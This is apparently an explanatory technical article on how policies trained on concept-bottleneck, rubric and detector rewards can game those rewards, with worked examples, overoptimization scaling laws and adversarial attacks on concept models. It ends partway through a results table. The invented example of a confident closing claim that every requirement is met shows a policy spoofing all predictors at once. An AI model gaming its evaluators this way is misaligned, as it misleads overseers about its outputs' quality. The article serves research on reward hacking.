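# Gaming of concept predictors by policies trained on concept-bottleneck rewards

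## How a reward is computed from named concepts

A concept-bottleneck reward scores an AI system's outputs during training in two steps. First, learned components called concept predictors predict whether an output has each of several named properties, such as "correct", "safe" or "contains six animals". Then a simple function, the aggregator, combines those predictions into a single number without receiving the output itself. People can read the list of concepts, look at each prediction and decide how much each concept should count, which they cannot do with most learned rewards. The main worry is spoofing, where the system being trained produces outputs that cause a predictor to falsely detect a concept.

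Few published experiments train a system on what they call a "concept-bottleneck reward", so most of the evidence on spoofing comes from rewards with the same structure but other names, such as checklists for written answers and object detectors for generated images.

### Learning a reward from preferences

Concept-bottleneck rewards are a variation on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for turning a raw language model into an assistant. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual pipeline. The model under training is the policy: given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to each possible response y. Developers first fine-tune it on good answers that people wrote. Then they show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better, since comparing answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. A second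 network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each response a score r(x, y). The standard assumption is that only the gap between two scores matters:

P(people prefer y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. In the last step, training adjusts the policy to increase the score of its responses minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting one. Developers include the penalty because the score is only a proxy for the quality people want, and without the penalty the policy may exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

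Those weaknesses are hard to see from the data. Liu and colleagues use a running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots, in which the models were asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and suggested checking the latest sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, presumably because it was right, but it was also far longer and more hedged. The label only records which answer won, so a reward model that had learned to favour long answers would get this pair right too. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, point to earlier work in which reward models picked up on length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, explain that this happens because a flexible model can fit a limited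 set of comparisons in many ways, some of which fail on new outputs.

Inspecting a reward model's internals explains its score only in part. The score is typically a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal representation of the text. A model like LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of these numbers, none of them named. Researchers can search for concepts afterwards. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this purpose, compares a concept's direction in the model's activations with the direction that produces the reward. In a reward model called Skywork, the direction for "agreement" had a cosine of 0.340 with the reward direction, and pushing the activations along it raised the reward linearly. A cosine of 0.34 still leaves most of the reward direction unexplained by this concept.

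### The bottleneck

The alternative is to choose the concepts first and build the network around them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named this design and gave a general recipe for it in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, although versions for particular tasks are older. A first stage g maps the input x to k concept values, and a second stage f maps those values to the final prediction, f(g(x)). They tested it on knee x-rays, using 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space to grade the severity of arthritis, and on photographs of birds, using 112 attributes such as wing colour to identify which of 200 species was shown. The x-ray models were no less accurate than ordinary networks. The bird models had error rates of 20% to 24%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

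In return, a person can correct the model. If a radiologist sees that the "bone spur" is an artefact, she can overwrite that value and rerun the second stage. Koh and colleagues simulated this on the x-ray task by filling in true concept values. Correcting two of the ten values reduced the typical error on the 0-to-3 severity scale from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They also tried finding the concepts after training, by fitting simple probes to an ordinary network. On the bird task, the probes got 9% of attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck. Probes also give no clear way to change one concept alone and see how the prediction changes.

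The benefit depends on how the two stages learn. When they learn together, developers must choose how much weight to give accuracy on the concepts relative to accuracy on the final task. With too little weight on the concepts, the x-ray model's concept values drifted from the real ones, and the second stage used them for something other than what their clinical names described. Replacing them with the true values made the model's predictions slightly worse.

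### The Concept Bottleneck Reward Model

Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, carry the design over to rewards. Their formula is

r(x, y) = w(x) · c(x, y) = w₁(x)c₁(x, y) + … + w_K(x)c_K(x, y)

where c₁ to c_K are the predictors' scores for K concepts and w₁ to w_K are weights. A small network computes the weights from the prompt alone, so that correctness can count for more in a medical question than in a request for a poem. Since the weights do not depend on the response, a policy answering a fixed prompt can only raise its reward by raising the concept scores.

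Suppose that for a question about a drug dose the weights are 0.6 for correctness, 0.3 for safety and 0.1 for readability. Response A scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, for a reward of 0.82. Response B scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, for a reward of 0.63. The gap of 0.19 implies a 55% chance that people prefer A. If a pharmacist checks the scores and finds that B is as correct as A, they can raise B's correctness score from 0.5 to 0.9. B's reward then becomes 0.87, which ranks it above A.

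In the actual model, each concept score is a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a variance, instead of a single number. The difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt is also Gaussian, with a mean equal to the difference of their means and a variance equal to the sum of their variances. This variance estimates the model's uncertainty about each concept in each pair.

Laguna and colleagues use that estimate to reduce the amount of labelling needed. Their data came from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses on ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. Having people provide all ten labels for every pair would be expensive, so the method trains the model on a few labels,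 ranks the missing ones by how useful they would be, obtains a batch and trains again. Of the rankings they compared, the best one chose the labels expected to most reduce the model's uncertainty about its predictions.

Over five random seeds, concept accuracy (how often the model correctly predicted which response did better on a concept) rose fastest with the uncertainty-reducing ranking. Preference accuracy (how often it predicted the preferred response) was about the same whichever labels were acquired.

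These results are narrow in scope. GPT-4o supplied the "true" concept labels, so concept accuracy measures agreement with GPT-4o. The simulated preference labels were a linear combination of the same ten concepts, so the experiment cannot show what happens when people care about something the list omits. Most importantly for spoofing, Laguna and colleagues trained no policy on the reward, so every response in the dataset came from a model that had not been trained to score well on these predictors.

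A concept score can also carry information beyond the concept in its label, as when a "readability" score also tracks length. This is called concept leakage. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, list several suspected causes, including a concept list too small for the task, which leads training to pack the missing information into the listed concepts. Continuous scores leave room for this extra information, and *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which puts a bottleneck in the policy instead of the reward, leaves its concept scores unrounded "to preserve information". *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn* (2021) reports that the learned concepts it examined did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

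### Checklists, detectors and probes

A general-purpose language model can serve as the concept predictor in place of small networks trained for the purpose. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) built a reward by asking GPT-3.5 to score each response on 13 named features, such as factuality, relevance and "too long", and fitting one weight per feature to human preferences. Because the weights are fixed and the predictors are separate, this is one of the purest examples of the two-stage form in the literature.

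Rubric rewards are a close relative and much more common in recent training experiments. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt, and each item on it is a criterion. A language model called the verifier judges whether a response meets each criterion, usually yes or no. In the explicit version that Gunjal and colleagues describe, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r(x, y) = Σ wⱼcⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

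An "essential" criterion has weight 1.0 and an "optional" one 0.3. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula, with negative weights for undesirable properties, so that a response earns credit for avoiding them.

A rubric reward resembles a concept bottleneck, with two differences. Koh and colleagues could test their "bone spur" predictor on thousands of x-rays because the concept stayed the same. In Gunjal and colleagues' data, a rubric has 7 to 20 criteria written for one prompt, and many of them will never be used again. The verifier is also a general model that takes each criterion as an instruction, so it can judge whether a criterion is met differently from the rubric's writer. Some criteria can be checked without a language model, however. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes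 a reward that uses fixed rules to check criteria such as a time or the position of a box in an image, and a language model only for the rest.

Aggregators also vary. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a reward for answering questions about images, violating a "pitfall" criterion cancels the credit for everything else. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This version did best overall in their tests, but it is no longer a bottleneck, because the judge sees the response and the criteria together and its rating can depend on something outside the rubric.

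For images, an object detector can serve as the concept predictor. In *T2I-R1*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train an image generator partly on a reward of this kind. A language model extracts the objects from the prompt, and the detector looks for each of them in the generated image. The basic reward is the fraction of objects detected. If the prompt gives a number, the reward is the fraction of objects with the right count. If it gives a spatial relation such as "left of", the reward is 0.6 times a score for the positions plus 0.4 times the fraction detected. The concepts are therefore properties such as "contains a dog" and "contains exactly four dogs", and the aggregator is an average. Jiang and colleagues average this reward with others, including an opaque model of human taste, so the full reward is not a concept bottleneck, although this part of it is.

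The feature probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from a language model's internal activations, fits the concept-bottleneck pattern most loosely. Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used one to train a policy to fix its own false claims. When the policy retracts or corrects a claim, the probe estimates the probability that this properly resolved the problem. It reads the activations of a copy of the starting model that stays frozen while the policy trains. The reward is the product of the probe's score and two others, for legibility and for staying on topic, which the starting model gives as a written judgment. Because the scores are multiplied, any score near zero brings the reward near zero, whereas in a weighted sum a high score could make up for a low one. Whether a correction is good is also close to the whole goal, rather than one component of quality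 like readability, so the reward depends mostly on a single predictor.

### What the bottleneck is supposed to buy

All of these designs are meant to offer a practical benefit and a statistical one. The practical benefit is that people can inspect the named parts, correct them and set their weights. This is harder during training than the radiologist example suggests. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of about 20,000 medical prompts, or some 320,000 responses in a single pass. If each response is judged on at least seven criteria, that makes over two million separate judgments, too many for people to correct one at a time. People can realistically check a sample, then repair a predictor or change a weight before the next run.

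The statistical argument is that a reward with few inputs should have fewer ways to depend on irrelevant features. Go and colleagues expect their model to be harder to exploit for this reason, since it can only combine features that people chose as meaningful. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) builds on their method but finds the features automatically, and likewise describes models that directly predict preference scores as black boxes prone to reward hacking.

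Koh and colleagues' best evidence for this half comes from a test with altered backgrounds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each species one kind of background in training and shuffling the backgrounds at test time. An ordinary network got the species wrong 63% of the time, and the bottleneck models 48% to 50%. The bottleneck models did better because many species share a concept such as wing colour, so the concept is less closely tied to any one background. Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to help. The test was also mild in one respect, because they shuffled the backgrounds at random rather than choosing ones that would fool the predictors.

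The bottleneck also only restricts what comes *after* the predictors. Each predictor is still a neural network that reads the full output, or a representation of it, and can respond to length, tone or texture as easily as an opaque reward model can. If ĉₖ is the predictor's score for concept k and cₖ is the score it should have given, the error in the reward is

Σ wₖ(ĉₖ − cₖ)

so each mistake by a predictor goes straight into the reward, multiplied by that concept's weight. In the drug-dose example, a response that moves the correctness score from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 0.24 in reward whether or not it is any more correct. On ordinary responses such errors may be rare and partly cancel out. What happens to them when training pushes a policy, step after step, towards whatever outputs raise the scores?

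## How optimization selects the predictors' mistakes

Training makes high-scoring outputs more common. An output can score highly because a predictor was wrong about it, so training also makes mistakes that raise scores more common, and they no longer cancel out with mistakes that lower scores. The damage depends mainly on whether the predictors tend to be wrong about the same outputs and on how often the starting policy produces those outputs.

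### Separating predictor error from other errors

A concept-bottleneck reward can differ from what people want even when every predictor is right. Suppose the true value of an output is

V = Σ w*ₖcₖ + u

where cₖ is the score that concept k deserves, w*ₖ is the weight people would give it on reflection, and u is the value of everything that no concept on the list names. The proxy reward, which is the number that training increases, is R = Σ wₖĉₖ. The gap between them is

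R − V = Σ wₖ(ĉₖ − cₖ) + Σ (wₖ − w*ₖ)cₖ − u

The terms, from left to right, are predictor error, weight error and unnamed quality. Spoofing exploits only predictor error. A policy can also gain reward by exploiting a badly chosen weight or by sacrificing a quality missing from the concept list. Better predictors would not prevent either of these.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole difference as a single "proxy gap". In its account, score and quality are correlated early in training. Strong optimization then moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. With a concept bottleneck, developers can check which term has grown, provided they can measure the true cₖ independently.

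### How quality rises and then falls

The standard measurements of this effect come from ordinary reward models, which have no named concepts. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how quality changes as optimization against a reward model continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and Gao and colleagues used most of those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The gold scores are therefore also a model's output, and they count as the truth only within the experiment.

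They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, with no change to the policy's weights. In reinforcement learning, the weights change. In both cases, they measured how far the resulting outputs had moved from the starting policy by d = √KL, with the KL divergence in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is approximately ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 responses moves the distribution by about 5.9 nats, and the best of 60,000 by about 10. The gain in gold reward followed these curves:

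best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α mostly sets how fast the gold reward climbs, and β sets how strongly it then bends down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 after 6.25 nats and vanishes by 25 nats. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. In this pattern, called overoptimization, the proxy reward tends to keep rising after the gold reward has started to fall, so a developer who watched only the proxy would miss the decline.

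Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data, not because a theory predicted them, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. However, they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at values up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the policy could be optimized further before the gold reward fell. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not overoptimize sooner. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training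 settings.

Why does the gold reward fall, instead of just levelling off? Random noise cannot explain it. If the proxy equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed, then each unit of proxy gain brings on average

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

units of true gain. With noise as variable as the true reward, half of the apparent gain is real. That is disappointing, but the true reward still goes up whenever the proxy does. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that length is good without limit, and optimization will eventually find answers far too long to be useful. This is their interpretation of β and not something they measured separately.

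The experiment probably understates the problem. Gao and colleagues note that reward models may be substantially correlated. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate confident prose, a policy that learns to write confidently will seem to improve. They also did not expect their models, from the GPT-3 series, to be able to actively manipulate the proxy, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that can.

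### What later work changed

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits them when GPT-4's judgments of which answer is better replace the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was not the only feature involved.

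The amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean rule, is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They model the problem as picking a winner from a set of responses whose true rewards are independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation σ. The highest of n such draws lies roughly σ√(2 ln n) above the average, and picking it costs about ln n nats. A budget of K nats can therefore buy a true gain of at most σ√(2K), which explains why gains initially grow with the square root of the KL divergence. The data impose a second limit, because M comparisons carry information about at most 2M responses. Together,

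gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Past the point where the two limits meet, moving further from the starting policy brings no more true gain and risks overoptimization. Since the data enter through a logarithm, doubling the useful budget requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gain followed √(ln M) with an R² of 0.992. ln M fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.990, while growth in proportion to M had an R² of only 0.571. The results are good evidence that extra data bring diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. They tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates reinforcement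 learning, and left human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

### Ten predictors and one phrasing

None of these experiments separates scattered mistakes from shared ones, but an invented example with ten concepts can. Suppose each concept has a weight of 1 and is present in 20% of the starting policy's outputs. Each predictor is positive for 95% of the outputs that have its concept and 10% of those that do not. The concepts occur independently, and each predictor's mistakes depend only on whether its own concept is present.

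A predictor then marks its concept as present in 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 27% of outputs, so the average output is credited with 2.7 concepts but has 2. If we keep only the outputs credited with all ten, the proxy reward rises from 2.7 to 10. Each credit is correct with probability 0.19/0.27, or about 70%, so these outputs have about 7 of the ten concepts on average, and only about 3% of them have all ten (0.70¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). The proxy reward has risen by 7.3 and the true number of concepts by 5. Almost a third of the proxy gain therefore comes from the predictors' errors, but the selected outputs are still far better than average.

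Selecting only outputs from a group with probability p multiplies the probability of each selected output by 1/p. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, ln(1/p). Outputs predicted to have all ten concepts have a total probability of 0.27¹⁰, so selecting them produces a KL divergence of 13.1 nats. Selecting outputs that truly have all ten produces 16.1 nats, because they are rarer, with a total probability of 0.2¹⁰.

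Next, suppose that 1% of outputs contain a particular phrasing, such as a confident closing statement that the answer meets every requirement, and that this phrasing makes all ten predictors mark their concepts as present. The phrasing is no more common in good outputs than in bad ones. Keeping only the outputs that contain it produces a distribution whose KL divergence from the original is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats.

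| Outputs kept | How common at the start | Cost in nats | Concepts reported | Concepts present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, before adding the phrasing | – | 0 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Credited with all ten by ordinary errors and real concepts | 1 in 490,000 | 13.1 | 10 | 7 |
| Truly having all ten | 1 in 9.8 million | 16.1 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Containing the phrasing | 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 10 | 2 |

Random errors reduce the gains from training, while an error that all the predictors share, and that is easy to trigger repeatedly, pulls the policy toward it. The phrasing gets the maximum reward with about a third of the effort of the next route, without improving the output. It scores slightly higher than outputs that really have all ten concepts, because each predictor misses 5% of real cases.

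The phrasing would also turn up much sooner in training. The medical run by Gunjal and colleagues sampled some 320,000 responses. In a run of that size, an unchanged policy would use the phrasing in about 3,200 responses. On average, fewer than one response would get credit for all ten concepts without it.

A KL penalty does not help here. Aouad and colleagues use the formula for the best policy under such a penalty, which multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. Two outputs with the same reward therefore keep the same odds relative to each other. Among outputs credited with all ten concepts, the starting odds favor those with the phrasing by nearly 5,000 to 1, and those odds stay the same at any penalty strength.

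Gradually weakening the penalty in this example also produces a rise and fall like the one Gao and colleagues measured. The true count climbs from 2 to about 2.6 after roughly 1 nat, because the policy initially favours real concepts as well as the phrasing. After 3.6 nats, 83% of outputs contain the phrasing, the proxy reward has reached 9.2 and the true count has dropped to 2.3. If the phrasing had not existed, the same 3.6 nats would have raised the true count to 4.8.

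The independence assumption makes real improvement look harder than it usually is. A careful answer is more likely than a careless one to be correct, complete and safe, so the real concepts tend to occur together. If 1% of the starting outputs had all ten concepts, selecting them would also require 4.6 nats, and the phrasing would have little advantage. A shared error is therefore most dangerous when the starting policy triggers it more often than it produces good answers. This also shows why a small KL divergence is poor evidence that nothing has gone wrong. Gao and colleagues caution that a very small but well-aimed change could substantially alter a policy's behaviour within a small KL budget.

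### What bounded scores rule out

Concept scores often lie between 0 and 1, or are simply yes or no. With fixed weights, the reward then cannot exceed the sum of the positive weights. An ordinary reward model's score usually has no upper limit, and a mathematical result gives some reason to want one.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error and ask when a KL penalty keeps the error under control. This depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A random variable is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. The authors prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, another policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

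This works by making enormous errors slightly more common. Suppose errors above t occur with probability 1/t³. A policy that produces an error above 1,000 in one output per thousand raises its average reward by about 1 or more, with a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.013 nats. If it instead produces an error above a million in one output per million, it gains as much reward with a divergence of less than 0.00003 nats. Almost all of its outputs stay the same, so their true value hardly changes. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

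A bounded reward rules this out, as Kwa and colleagues point out, because no single output can have an enormous error. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of K nats can change the average of a bounded quantity by at most √(K/2) times its range. At 0.01 nats, training can move the average reward by at most about 7% of the range, whatever errors the predictors make. But the limit reaches the full range at 2 nats, which is less than the 4.6 nats the phrasing requires and the roughly 10 nats reached in the best-of-n experiments that Gao and colleagues ran.

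The advantage over ordinary reward models may also be smaller than the theorem suggests. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They also ran an automated search for token sequences that score highly on the reward model Starling 7B. The best sequence it found was so improbable under their starting policy that producing it in 1% of outputs would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise average reward by less than 0.03. The search did not cover every possible sequence, so they cannot rule out heavy tails. A KL penalty is effective against strange strings like this one, but much less effective against a fluent sentence that the policy already writes now and then.

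Overoptimization can happen even if these reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens. But they say the independence assumption "seems to be violated in practice". They think this explains the falling curves in Gao and colleagues' experiments, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

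Their counterexample shows that optimization can fail even when the error depends only slightly on the true value. Let the true value V follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the proxy reward be V plus an error. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise it is zero. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, and none of its errors is heavy-tailed. Yet as the proxy reward required for selection rises, the average true value of the selected outputs tends to 0, the same as before selection. Excellent outputs are rarer than mediocre ones with a large error in their favour, so the mediocre ones fill the top of the ranking.

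Yes-or-no concepts create some of this dependence. A predictor can give false credit only for an absent concept, so an output with every concept cannot receive a positive error. The reassuring theorem does not apply to such a reward, and it also assumes that true value has no upper limit. Dependence of this sort need not be ruinous, since it was present in the ten-concept example and the true count still rose to 7 without the phrasing. The damage there came from an error common to all ten predictors, which a ceiling on each score does not prevent.

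A ceiling on the reward can make a shared error harder to correct. With equal weights, ten yes-or-no reports have only 11 possible totals, so many very different outputs get the same reward. Wang and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of simplified evaluators, which may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. Once a phrasing that exploits the error gets the maximum reward, a better answer cannot receive more, so training does not favor it.

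### When the predictors share an encoder

Concept predictors are often closely related, which probably makes one phrasing more likely to fool all of them than if separate teams had built each one from different data and a different base model. Laguna and colleagues used a single language model, LLaMA-2 7B, to compute all their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each response. Their ten predictors therefore work from the same representation of the text. GPT-4o also labelled all ten concepts, so the predictors could have learned the same labelling mistakes.

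A shared encoder creates two routes to shared error. If it gives two responses the same embedding, every predictor must score them identically, even when one has a concept that the other lacks. The second route is clearest when each predictor is linear. Write φ for the embedding and let predictor k compute ηₖ·φ, where ηₖ is its list of learned weights. Then the whole reward is

Σ wₖ(ηₖ·φ) = (Σ wₖηₖ)·φ

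The expression on the right has the same form as the usual reward model that Liu and colleagues describe, a single weighted sum of the encoder's output. The names of the concepts constrain how the ηₖ are learned, which may well improve the combined weights. But for a given set of weights wₖ, a policy can raise the reward by moving the embedding in one direction, without having to fool ten predictors one by one. Predictors that use a curve to keep their scores between 0 and 1 behave roughly the same way for small changes.

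Even before training, the total error depends heavily on how correlated the predictors' errors are. Suppose ten errors each have standard deviation s. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 3.2s if they are uncorrelated, 7.4s if every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and 10s if they are perfectly correlated. Adding more predictors reduces the relative error only to the extent that each makes mistakes that the others don't.

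The best evidence on shared encoders comes from ordinary reward models, which researchers have combined into ensembles to try to prevent overoptimization. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained the same language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed and, with it, the sample of text the model learned from. They then turned each copy into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. For each task and model size, this produced 25 reward models in five groups, each group sharing a starting network.

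The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their ratings diverged under optimization. When one model picked the best of several responses, models built on the same pretrained network rated its choices too generously, while those built on a different one rated them markedly lower. The difference persisted in larger models. Reinforcement learning further reduced the agreement between reward models, especially between those with different pretrained networks. Models with the same pretrained network therefore shared mistakes that did not show up in their test accuracy.

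More diverse ensembles helped more. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, with best-of-n sampling and the largest reward models, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretrained network and 90% for one built from five different networks. The judge was a reference reward, a larger model used only for checking. However, it was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, and PaLM-2, a second judge without that training, found more reward hacking.

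Even in the diverse ensembles, the members shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot for helpfulness, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. When they trained a model to write better summaries, the summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. Each of these habits raised the scores from every member of the ensemble, so averaging the scores did not remove it. Separate pretraining can protect against the quirks of one encoder, but not against a pattern that every model learns from the same preference data.

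In the same experiments, Eisenstein and colleagues also trained summarizers with a reward closer to a named concept, a classifier for factual consistency. The summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. This may not be spoofing, because a short, vague summary can be entirely consistent with its source. The classifier may have scored the summaries correctly while they lost something it was not built to measure.

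Eisenstein and colleagues' explanation of why the ensembles failed also matters for concept predictors that estimate their own uncertainty. Members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases, so disagreement is a useful warning there. Far from the training data, they can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction and agree with one another. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that other uncertainty estimates fail the same way if they ignore how far an output is from the training data. The variances in Laguna and colleagues' model might also fail this way, but no one has trained a policy against that model, so there is no evidence either way.

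Ensembles that need less computation tend to share more between members. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a sturdier reward model, describes earlier work that saved computation by putting several linear predictors on one encoder. According to the paper, a comparison found such ensembles less effective against reward hacking than ones in which each member also makes small changes to the encoder, a technique called LoRA. This fits the algebra above, since the predictors no longer receive exactly the same numbers when each member alters the encoder.

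Updating the predictors while the policy trains does not automatically solve the problem either. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model access to the policy's changing internal activations and keep retraining the reward model's final layers, but freeze the language model underneath. This raised win rates by 5 to 8 points on a benchmark of chatbot answers. However, the method builds its new training pairs from the responses that the reward model itself scored highest and lowest, so if a spoofed response scores highest, the update treats it as the better answer.

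Predictors of different concepts are less likely to share mistakes than the members of these ensembles, which were all trained to judge the same thing. A phrasing that makes an answer seem more correct may not make it seem more readable, and a verbosity predictor with a negative weight would penalize padding that other predictors reward. Testing each predictor separately doesn't show how much this helps, because it doesn't measure how often their mistakes overlap. If ten predictors are each 90% accurate, all ten are wrong about one output in ten billion when their mistakes are independent, and about one in ten when their mistakes coincide.

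## Inputs built to fool concept predictors

The phrasing that fooled all ten predictors was a made-up example, and real predictors might not have that weakness. Several groups have looked for real weaknesses in image classifiers built on Koh and colleagues' design by searching for inputs that make a concept predictor wrong. None of them trained a policy, so their results show which mistakes exist but not which ones a policy would find during training.

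### How a tiny change adds up

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misjudge it. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Suppose a simple concept predictor takes a colour photograph 224 pixels square, which consists of about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. It multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001 and adds up the results. An attacker who knows the weights can raise each number that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lower the others by 0.01. Each change adds only 0.00001 to the score, but together they add 1.5. If a logistic function converts the score to a probability, an increase from 0 to 1.5 raises the predictor's confidence that the concept is present from 50% to 82%.

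Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by about 0.004, because most of the changes would cancel out. The attack is nearly 400 times stronger only because the attacker knows which way to move each number. In a real network, the attacker gets this information from the gradient, which shows how fast and in which direction the score responds to small changes in each pixel of the current image. The attacker takes a small step in the best direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

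### Erasing and introducing concepts

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, used gradients in this way to attack concept bottleneck models. Their attacks were designed to change the concepts but keep the model's final answer the same, which makes the tampering harder to notice than in the usual attack, where the final answer changes. In one example, the model's value for a bone spur in a knee x-ray rises to a very high level while its grade for the severity of the arthritis stays the same. A doctor who trusted the concept might prescribe drugs or surgery for a spur that does not exist.

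Write g(x) for the concept scores of an image x, f for the stage that turns them into a label, and δ for the change to the image. The attacker looks for the δ that will

maximize D(g(x), g(x + δ)), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i and f(g(x + δ)) = f(g(x))

D measures how much the concepts change, and ε is the most that any pixel's value may change. In an erasure attack, D is the number of concepts whose scores fall below the threshold for "present", usually 0.5. In an introduction attack, it is the number of absent concepts whose scores rise above that threshold. A confounding attack combines the two.

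Sinha and colleagues attacked models for handwritten digits, bird photographs and knee x-rays. They drew 500 test images from each set and skipped those that the model already labelled wrongly or whose concepts it largely misjudged. On the birds, with a pixel budget ε of 0.2, they obtained these results:

| Training method | Species error | Concept error | Concepts erased | Concepts introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
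| Joint | 19% | 13% | 66% | 33% |
| Sequential | 24% | 7% | 56% | 30% |
| Hybrid | 21% | 11% | 59% | 31% |
| Joint, with defence | 27% | 19% | 32% | 13% |
| Hybrid, with defence | 28% | 18% | 23% | 23% |

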